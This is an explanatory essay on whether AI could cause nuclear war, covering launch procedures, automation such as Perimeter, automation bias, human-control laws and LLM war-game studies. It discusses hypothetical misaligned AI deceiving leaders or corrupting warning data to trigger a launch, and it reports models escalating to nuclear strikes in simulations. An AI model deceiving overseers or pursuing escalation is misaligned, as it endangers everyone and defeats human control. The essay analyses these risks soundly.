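# Could an AI system start a nuclear war? The proposed pathways and how risk analysts judge them

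## How nuclear launch decisions are made and what is claimed about AI

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but only the United States has used them in war, against Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Strategists have argued ever since about how a second nuclear war might begin, and over the past decade they have added artificial intelligence (AI) to the possible causes. Early in 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its symbolic Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) links the move to fears about AI in nuclear decisions.

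People who think an AI could start a nuclear war propose several pathways, each a series of steps that must all happen before anyone uses a weapon. A state might let an AI decide whether to launch. An AI might deceive the people who can order a launch, or break into the systems that warn of attack. All of these pathways involve nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on a response and sends launch orders. How plausible a pathway is depends a good deal on how NC3 works.

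### Deterrence and the pressure to fire quickly

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain. The threat is weak unless the victim can still retaliate after being hit, so nuclear states try to keep a second-strike force, the weapons they expect to survive an attack and be able to fire back. For the United States, these are mainly the missiles on submarines at sea. Its land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sit in fixed silos that an enemy can target. To be sure of using them in a large attack, a president has to launch them after sensors report incoming missiles but before those missiles land, which is called launch on warning.

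No rule requires the president to launch before an incoming attack lands. *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher's explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that American policy also allows the president to "ride out" an attack and respond with whatever weapons remain. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses that Congress required, argues for keeping the faster option. It reasons that Russia is less likely to try to destroy American weapons on the ground if it knows the president might launch them before they are hit. The study acknowledges that launching quickly leaves less time to gather information, consult, and think about consequences.

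### From sensor report to launch order

The American NC3 network consists of about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how a warning moves through the network. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost immediately. The data go to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command in Colorado; to Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command judge how likely it is that the attack is real. Officers then add progressively more senior people to a conference call, and the president joins if the threat still seems credible. If the attack looked massive,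 they would probably call the president immediately.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), by Bruce Blair, gives the fullest public timetable for a launch decision during a Russian missile attack. Blair was a former missile launch officer and a longtime critic of launch on warning, and his timetable is an outsider's unofficial reconstruction.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
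|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles and send data to the warning teams |
| 4 | The teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; the teams confirm the attack |
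| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon command center sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to launch |

Chambers and colleagues list three checks against a false alarm: human analysts interpret the data in light of the international situation, two independent kinds of sensor (such as infrared satellites and radar) must agree, and a conference weighs all the evidence. But the radars can't detect anything for about ten minutes. On Blair's timetable, the president has already been briefed by then, and Knight-Boyle notes that he could decide to launch before any radar data arrive. The best technical check on a false warning, agreement between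 the sensors, may therefore come only while the president is already deciding.

Only the president can give the order. The Congressional Research Service writes in a separate note on launch authority that he needs no agreement from the military or Congress, and that neither can overrule him. Even the secretary of defense has no role in confirming the order, according to Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018). The "nuclear codes" of popular accounts are on a card and verify the president's identity, but they do not unlock the weapons. After checking them, the command center turns his choice into a coded message of about 150 characters, which contains the codes that unlock the weapons.

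The launch crews compare part of the message with codes in their own safes and fire if the two match. Knight-Boyle points out that the crews have almost no information about why the order came, so they cannot judge whether it is lawful or sensible. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty ICBMs. Two crews turning their keys are enough to launch, even if the other three refuse, and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

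The president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch, according to estimates reported by the Congressional Research Service. Blair's timetable leaves seven minutes, and in his 2018 article he wrote that some situations would leave six or fewer, after a briefing as short as thirty seconds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, estimates two or three minutes at best. These figures seem to differ mostly because each author allows a different amount of time for assessing the warning and carrying out the order. The total time from launch to impact is not in much doubt. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, start from a flight time of under thirty minutes and subtract two minutes to launch ICBMs or twelve to launch from submarines, which leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for detection, assessment and decision combined. Missiles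 from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in about half the flight time.

Analysts disagree more about what those minutes do to a president. Chambers and colleagues reject the idea that a warning leads automatically to a launch. They describe the president and his advisers going back and forth between working out what is happening and considering options, with a launch possible but not the default. Blair thought this view far too comfortable. He described officers following checklists and firmly expecting the president to authorize a response, and he quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, on "a system structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch." The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a president can be free not to launch even while everyone around him presses him to do so. No president is known to have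 faced the choice with a large attack apparently on its way, so there is no record of whether one would resist that pressure.

An unprompted order from the president to strike would set off a slower process. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked his own operations center why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. Officers must refuse an illegal order, though the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Blair was again less confident, and thought a determined president could push the commanders into a first strike. Still, officers would have more time to question an unprompted order than one given during an apparent attack. A person or AI system trying to cause a launch by deception would therefore have an easier time faking an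 incoming attack than inventing a reason to strike first.

Less is public about other nuclear states. According to AI Frontiers, authority in China rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. China officially promises not to use nuclear weapons first. In Russia the president holds the authority. The defense minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have their own terminals, but outsiders do not know whether the president needs their cooperation. Russian leaders have about as little time to decide as American ones, since American ICBMs can also reach Russia in under thirty minutes. Russia also inherited Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to transmit a launch order after an attack has killed the leadership. Published accounts differ on how much of it works without people.

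### Deliberate, accidental, unauthorized and inadvertent war

A nuclear war is deliberate if a leader with the authority to order it does so with a roughly correct understanding of the situation. It is accidental if a weapon launches or explodes without anyone deciding that it should, and unauthorized if someone without the authority fires one. It is inadvertent if it begins because one side wrongly believes it is under attack or about to be. Many writers also call a launch on a false alarm "accidental." The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) sorts the possibilities into seven classes, one of which is "misinformed."

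Safeguards are much stronger against accidental and unauthorized launch than against inadvertent war. To prevent the first two, the United States has coded locks on its weapons, keys that several people must turn together, and codes to authenticate every order. Knight-Boyle judges the chance of an unintended launch without a presidential order to be extremely low. But these measures don't prevent inadvertent war, in which the real president gives a properly authenticated order based on a mistaken belief and the crews carry it out correctly.

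The mistaken belief could also arise during a real conflict, if leaders misread what the enemy has done or intends. Chambers and colleagues worry more about this than about a massive American strike against a nonexistent threat, which they consider extremely unlikely. They point out that in past false alarms, people caught the error before the president had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher likewise reports that most analysts now see miscalculation or escalation (a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict) as a greater risk than a surprise attack.

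### Three claims about AI

"AI could start a nuclear war" can mean three quite different things, and evidence for one of them often does duty for another.

The claim that an AI could start a nuclear war can mean that it would do so deliberately. This would require a misaligned AI, a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and its aim would have to be war itself or something that war would serve. The AI would also need a way into the launch sequence, through authority that someone gave it, a leader's beliefs, or the warning data. The people at that point would have to miss what was happening or fail to stop it. Laboratory experiments can provide evidence about the aims of AI systems, and knowledge of command systems can provide evidence about access. A case for the whole claim needs both, plus a reason to think the human checks would fail.

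The claim can also mean that a person or a state uses AI to provoke a war. A war that a third party provokes between two other states is called a catalytic war. This pathway does not depend on the AI's own goals. The evidence would have to show that somebody has the motive, that AI lets them do something that older methods of forgery and hacking did not, and that the targeted state would respond with nuclear weapons instead of waiting to find out more.

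The third meaning is that AI makes a war that nobody planned more likely. Defenders of this claim have to show that AI adds to the baseline risk, which is the chance of nuclear war in a given period without the AI effect in question. This is hard to show directly because, as the National Academies stress, nuclear war is so rare that there is little direct evidence from which to estimate its probability. Defenders therefore have to combine evidence on how often AI warning tools err compared with the systems they replace, whether officers under pressure accept a machine's output against their own judgement (automation bias), and whether AI makes states less sure that their second-strike force would survive. Some of these effects could instead lower the risk. Chris McGuire, a former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, expects AI to be hugely beneficial to early warning.

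The AI Frontiers commentary argues that AI will not start a nuclear war, but that it is making a war started by humans more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of new weapons. Its argument for the first claim is mainly that leaders do not hand over the most important decision of their lives and would not follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. This is a strong argument against the pathway in which a state delegates the launch decision to an AI. It is much weaker against an AI that corrupts warning data or feeds a leader false reports, because neither requires delegation. Press coverage of language models choosing nuclear strikes in simulated crises also does not establish that an AI would aim at war. The simulations give the model a role and a menu of moves, so they cannot show that a model would seek that role or be able to obtain it.

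### What the films assume

Films linked AI to nuclear war long before policymakers did, arguably beginning with *The Invisible Boy* in 1957. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American president hands control of the arsenal to a computer sealed inside a mountain, which joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to force humanity to obey. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defense network called Skynet comes to see all people as a threat and starts a nuclear war to get rid of them. Both stories assume that the machine has launch authority, forms a hostile aim on its own, and faces no effective human check.

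*WarGames* (1983) is a less fitting example than its reputation suggests, because its computer has no hostile aim. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* sums up the film, accurately but incompletely, as a story about an out-of-control machine bringing the world to the brink. The computer gets control of the missiles after a drill in which some launch officers refuse to turn their keys, but it is trying to win a game that a teenager asked it to play.

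No publicly known system has the authority to start a nuclear war. The United States has had a written policy of keeping a human in the loop since 2022, and the American and Chinese leaders made a similar statement in 2024. Perimeter, the system closest to those in films, was designed for retaliation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Dumbacher expects that any machine learning in the modernized network will probably be used for planning, combining intelligence data and early warning. McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to sum up American policy as a ban on AI in NC3, because the restriction applies to the decision to use the weapons.

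No public evidence shows that any AI system has formed the aim of starting a war. The idea that one could is not absurd, because AI systems sometimes pursue aims that their developers did not intend, but it does not describe any known part of a nuclear command system.

The missing human check is inaccurate for the United States today, where analysts, senior officers and the president all stand between a sensor and a launch. Presidents' record is also fairly reassuring. *A Sobering Duty*, a study of each president's dealings with the command system by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that presidents were by and large horrified by the war plans they saw and tried to avoid nuclear use. But people can only check the information that reaches them, and *WarGames* is more realistic about this than the other two films. For much of its last act, the danger is that a general whose forces are ready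 to fire will respond to Soviet missiles that appear on his screen but do not exist. He decides to wait, and no missiles land.

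## Giving an AI a part in the launch decision

A government could build an AI into its own launch decision, so this pathway requires no hacking or deception. It would lead to nuclear war only if the AI's output affected whether weapons were launched, the AI called for a launch that the facts didn't justify, and the people around it went along or had no chance to object. How plausible this is depends mostly on the AI's job.

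### From maintenance to automatic launch

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists eight such jobs. The list comes from a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, co-organized the roundtable and helped pay for it. Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at MIT and former Joint Staff official, wrote the participants a background paper that rates many of the same jobs. The last column below combines the participants' judgements with his.

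| Use | What the AI would do | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulate nuclear explosions and the aging and safety of warheads | Lower |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Monitor equipment and predict failures | Lower |
| Force management | Help with logistics, training and deployments | Lower |
| Planning | Draft and check war plans and targeting | Fairly low |
| Communications | Route messages and find new paths around damaged links | Fairly low |
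| Situation monitoring | Combine sensor and intelligence data, including early warning | Disputed |
| Decision-making | Support leaders' conferences and advise the president or commanders | Extreme |
| Force direction | Anything from keeping links open to launching automatically | Low to extreme |

The participants thought AI support for decision-making could present extreme risks because it "potentially automates the occurrence of a global catastrophic event." This reason applies more to automatic launch than to advice, which automates nothing unless the recipient follows it. The two need to be judged separately because the case against automatic launch is much stronger.

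### The case that leaders will not delegate

AI Frontiers gives both technical and political reasons why governments will not delegate the launch decision. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and nobody has data on fighting a nuclear war with modern arsenals. A government would also have to be sure that an enemy couldn't steer the system by manipulating its inputs, and engineers have found that kind of robustness very hard to achieve.

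The political part of the argument matters more, since engineers may overcome the technical obstacles. AI Frontiers argues that leaders are unlikely to let an AI choose even a Supreme Court nominee. An elected leader who proposed giving AI control of the nuclear arsenal could expect a public outcry, because only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time." Autocrats are even less inclined to share power. Militaries also have little need for AI in nuclear war. In conventional war it is useful for finding and hitting moving targets, but nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

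The Chinese evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study covers published requests and a project on nuclear launch would probably be secret. The rest of the evidence is convincing for a leader who is alive, in touch with his forces, and choosing whether to start a nuclear war, but much less so for what a leader might arrange for the hours after his own death. Soviet leaders guarded their authority as closely as anyone, yet they built a partly automatic system for that situation.

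### Perimeter and the fear of losing the leadership

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how Perimeter worked. Once someone activated it, the system began monitoring for an attack, using radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

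On this account, a person still made the final decision, though a fairly junior one who knew little about what had happened outside. The system followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it could be built without examples of nuclear war. It may still be active in some form.

Long explains Perimeter's appeal by comparing the two superpowers. A government that fears a strike on its leaders can authorize commanders to launch if they lose contact, or it can arrange a clear line of succession. The United States has done both at various times. The Soviet Union had no clear succession, and its civilian leaders and generals did not trust each other enough for delegation. Perimeter let the leaders make retaliation more certain without naming an heir or giving any general the power to fire while the leaders were alive. The jealousy AI Frontiers attributes to autocrats could therefore also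 favor automation, because a ruler who won't share authority with people may prefer to leave it to a machine.

Perimeter may have made a mistaken war less likely in one respect. A leader who is confident that his forces will retaliate after his death has less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning, and the system waited for an actual explosion. It could still have led to a mistaken launch if its sensors registered something else as a nuclear blast while communications were down and the official in the bunker already expected war.

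Other governments could have the same motive, especially those with small arsenals and leaders whom an enemy might kill in a first strike. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. It does not specify whether a machine or officers with standing orders would carry out the strike. Long imagines a ruler who refuses to name a successor and wants an AI imitation of his judgement to take over. Long considers it an open question whether anyone could build one, and puts the idea at the extreme end of the range of risk.

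The United States has less need of an automated chain of command because its submarines are likely to survive a first strike. ChinaTalk also argued that Russia might need one and the United States does not. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have nevertheless called for an American "dead hand" since 2019, arguing that newer weapons leave too little time to respond. Few scholars agree with them. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, even people relatively optimistic about automation see substantial risk in removing humans from the decision.

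### Automation as a threat

A state might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent into backing down. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Strategists often compare such a crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage, since only the other driver can avoid the crash. An automatic launch system might give a leader the same advantage, because it would carry out the threat even when doing so had become irrational.

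Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments with British respondents, which they summarized for a wider audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026). In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO's missiles or aircraft. The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon, whether Britain should join an attack anyway, and how likely Russia was to launch by mistake.

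| Respondents | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | Effect on support for defying the threat | Effect on the perceived chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up 12.3 percentage points | Down; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Up more than 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Up | Down, but not statistically significant | Up |
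| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | None (about 39% in both versions) | Down about 9 points | None significant |

The results for the public are fairly clear on credibility but less clear on whether people would back down. Even in the first sample, 42 to 47 percent of respondents supported defying the threat. Its respondents were also told that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that sentence from the later studies because a real system might well include an override. The effect on support was then no longer statistically significant among the public, as one would expect if the threat depends on the leader being unable to stop the machine. But chance could also explain the change, and legislators who read the milder wording did become less willing to fight.

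The legislators' answers are harder to interpret. They thought Russia equally likely to use a nuclear weapon in both versions, yet automation made them more reluctant to take the risk. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to justify to voters. The sample was small, and each legislator read both versions, so some may have reacted to the obvious contrast between them. Because they found no effect on credibility, the researchers conclude that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited."

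In every version of the experiments' scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin had issued the order, and in the automatic version they had also confirmed that the system was on. A real target would have to decide whether to believe this, and a leader who publicly gave up control would have good reason to keep a secret way of taking it back. The experiments also measured how people respond to an automated threat, not whether a leader would dare to make one. They identify a motive that AI Frontiers overlooks, which is that giving up control may help a leader win a game of chicken, but they provide no evidence that any government has acted on it.

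### How an adviser could acquire more influence

An AI could take on an advisory role gradually, without one dramatic decision. An American president already has a decision aid, a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. Long describes how software could replace it step by step. The military could put the same pages on a tablet, then link them to existing databases. Later, the software could infer what a president wanted to know but didn't know how to ask for. Eventually it could recommend courses of action, with pros and cons, as a human adviser does. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but would probably add risk.

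Support for the early steps is easy to find, even among people who reject automatic launch. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) expects the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions to outweigh the benefits, but he also wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. A tool for studying escalation in peacetime could easily become one that officers consult during a crisis.

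The Federation of American Scientists calls it "function creep" when a tool for a supporting job moves into a more dangerous one. It recommends "firebreaks" that would require a new review, new testing and fresh authorization before any such move. This is sensible but would be hard to enforce, because a tool can gain influence without any formal change in its job. For example, if a tool's summaries prove reliable, busy officers may stop reading the material behind them.

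AI Frontiers is probably right that a president would trust his own judgement over an AI's advice if he knew where the advice came from and had time to question it. But AI can also shape what human advisers tell him. According to Long, machine learning already does much of the initial processing of American satellite images, which are the basis for much nuclear and conventional targeting. He sees no sign that this has been dangerous so far, and thinks it may prevent errors such as the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Still, this use of AI shows that it can contribute to a nuclear plan without a leader ever deciding to consult it.

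### Do people accept a machine's mistakes?

Bad advice from an AI is dangerous only if people follow it, and automation bias could make them more likely to do so. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

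In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, the public followed the AI's wrong advice in 9 percent of the trials analyzed. Across the experiment, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them.

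Kahn and colleagues think that military education may help, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, which complicates the comparison. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. That is hardly better than guessing between two answers, so the public had good reason to accept advice. The timing also differed, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

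The experiment therefore counts against the idea that soldiers will accept whatever a computer tells them, but it cannot show how a general or a president would behave if a large attack seemed to be on its way. The stakes might make people more skeptical of a machine, while checklists and having only minutes to decide might make them less so. Reliability could also make the problem worse. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Officers who had used a warning tool for ten years without a serious error might be badly prepared when it made one.

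Teaching officers to ignore computers would not be safe, because people can also distrust a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### What the pledges and laws require

Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep people in charge. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House account. The statement was political and had no legal force. It did not define "human control" or "decision", and it created no way to check compliance. AI Frontiers describes it as an agreement never to give AI the authority to initiate a launch, which is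 a fair reading of its purpose, but the wording does not limit the use of AI in early warning, planning or advice. Britain and France have also made some level of public commitment to human control. Russia, the one state known to have built a partly automatic system, had made no such pledge when Schwartz and Horowitz published their study.

A month after the meeting in Peru, Congress put a similar principle into American law. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in the legislative archive AGORA) makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One of these safeguards is the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. The section also records the "sense of Congress," a nonbinding opinion, that AI could strengthen early warning and communications and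 make planning more efficient, provided the military takes care not to expose critical systems to compromise. It contains no outright ban, funding limit or penalty.

Congress considered stronger language than Section 1638. The House passed a version that would have prohibited federal spending on launching nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lack meaningful human control, according to *Why Humans Not AI Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024), an article by FCNL, a Quaker lobby group that supported the measure. Senator Edward Markey proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Section 1638 mentions only executing them, so it clearly covers the officers who turn the keys but not necessarily the people and software that inform the president.

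The executive branch had already adopted the broader rule. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* reports that an October 2024 framework prohibits using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing a nuclear decision, and allows no waivers. A president can change the framework without Congress, but at least part of it appears to have survived. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, an article about the 2026 bills, lists the ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions among restrictions already reflected in Pentagon policy.

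Three Democratic senators have tried to write firmer limits into law this year. Elissa Slotkin's bill, introduced in March, would prohibit using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, according to her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026). In June, Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill to restrict AI in the use of nuclear weapons, and Adam Schiff introduced one that would give the Pentagon's existing restriction the force of law.

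The annual defense bill has a better chance of passing than any of these. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version for fiscal 2027 on June 10, with rules on military AI that stress human judgement and responsibility. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, lists a ban on using AI to decide a nuclear launch among the bill's provisions. Congress has not settled the text, and in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges it to include strong limits.

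### What "a human in the loop" leaves open

A ban on letting AI decide would rule out a fully automatic launch system, but it would do much less about a president who makes the decision himself while depending on AI for everything he knows. If one system reports that an attack is under way, a second ranks the possible responses, and the president approves the first on the list with three minutes left, a human has still made the decision and other humans have carried it out. That arrangement would probably satisfy both the Biden–Xi statement and section 1638. So would one in which the president used AI only to find documents and argued over the evidence with advisers who had studied it themselves.

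The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because nuclear states have no agreed definitions or rules for applying it. It warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that omits creative alternatives. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) asks for "meaningful" human control, a stricter standard that still needs a test for what counts as meaningful.

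One test is whether the human would notice if the machine were wrong. This depends on having evidence that did not pass through the same system, enough time to examine it, and advisers willing to disagree. Exercises could measure some of this by giving a team false outputs and counting how often they catch them. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends evaluating people and AI together in realistic conditions, instead of the model alone.

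Such exercises would have to be harder than the aircraft experiment. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the rounds where participants could check the AI's answer by looking at the plane. They left out the rounds with a hidden feature because participants couldn't verify the advice. A president told that missiles are coming is closer to the participants in those excluded rounds, since he can't look for himself and may have to decide before anyone can confirm the warning.

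## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

The danger of an AI adviser would depend partly on what it recommends. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by putting large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, into simulated crises and recording their choices. People who think AI is prone to nuclear escalation usually cite these experiments. The models escalate a great deal in some of them, but how much depends heavily on the game's rules and on the prompt, the written instructions a model receives.

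Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues developed the method in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), where five models ran simulated countries without human oversight. Elbaum and Panter, who reused the design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), explain that one model played eight countries at once, and each country chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The researchers scored every action, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

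All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only one without the usual training to produce answers that people rate highly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. In this scoring, it takes thirty peace talks to cancel out one nuclear action, so a few outliers can raise a model's average a lot.

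The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. But the game had no nuclear options, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. It therefore can't show whether models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons.

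### Payne's 21 games

Most of the recent headlines are about an experiment by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two powers resemble the superpowers around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and more warheads, while State Beta has a much larger army and a risk-taking leader. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal of its intentions and an action. The action did not have to match the signal, and both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a 30-step "escalation ladder," an idea Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman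 Kahn. Each step had a number for scoring, but the models received only the descriptions.

| Steps on the ladder | Score | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| 8 concessions | −95 to −5 | From symbolic restraint to complete surrender |
| 1 return to the start | 0 | Forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
| 11 non-nuclear steps | 3 to 100 | From formal protests to all-out conventional war |
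| 4 nuclear signals and threats | 125 to 350 | From a public hint to a demand backed by targeting the enemy's forces |
| 3 kinds of limited nuclear use | 450 to 725 | From one strike on a military target to several |
| 2 threats against cities | 850 and 950 | A demand for surrender, then a last warning |
| 1 all-out nuclear war | 1000 | An attack on the capital and population centers |

After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities counted as ordinary nuclear threats until one side had crossed the line at 450. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

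The program also simulated accidents. Any action at the level of nuclear signaling or above had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that took the action learned that the escalation was unintended.

The results below give the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given score.

| Model | Nuclear signaling (125+) | "Tactical use" (450+) | "Strategic threat" (850+) | All-out war (1000) |
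|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Claude threatened cities more often than the other models but never attacked one. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was warned of an imminent enemy first strike. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war but reached it twice, when the accident rule raised a last warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in another to all-out war (1000). *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says that Payne glosses over this in places. The criticism is fair, because although he explains it clearly in his main text, several of his footnotes record GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war.

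Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than anything else. It reached 450 in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and lost every one of those games against another model, but with a deadline it reached 450 every time and won 75 percent. On the last turn of a race for minerals that it was losing, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." It then ordered a tactical strike and won. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. Some of those scenarios were also far more frightening, including one in which the opponent was working to overthrow the model's government.

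No model chose any of the eight concessions, however badly it was losing. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

### Where the 95 percent comes from

Payne's paper found that both sides used nuclear signaling in 95 percent of games and, separately, that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games. Each figure works out to 20 of 21 games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the figure to signals and threats. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* applied it to actual use and quoted a blog post in which Payne called nuclear use "near-universal." Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons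 in 95% of AI war games* went further and reported at least one detonation in 20 of the 21 games.

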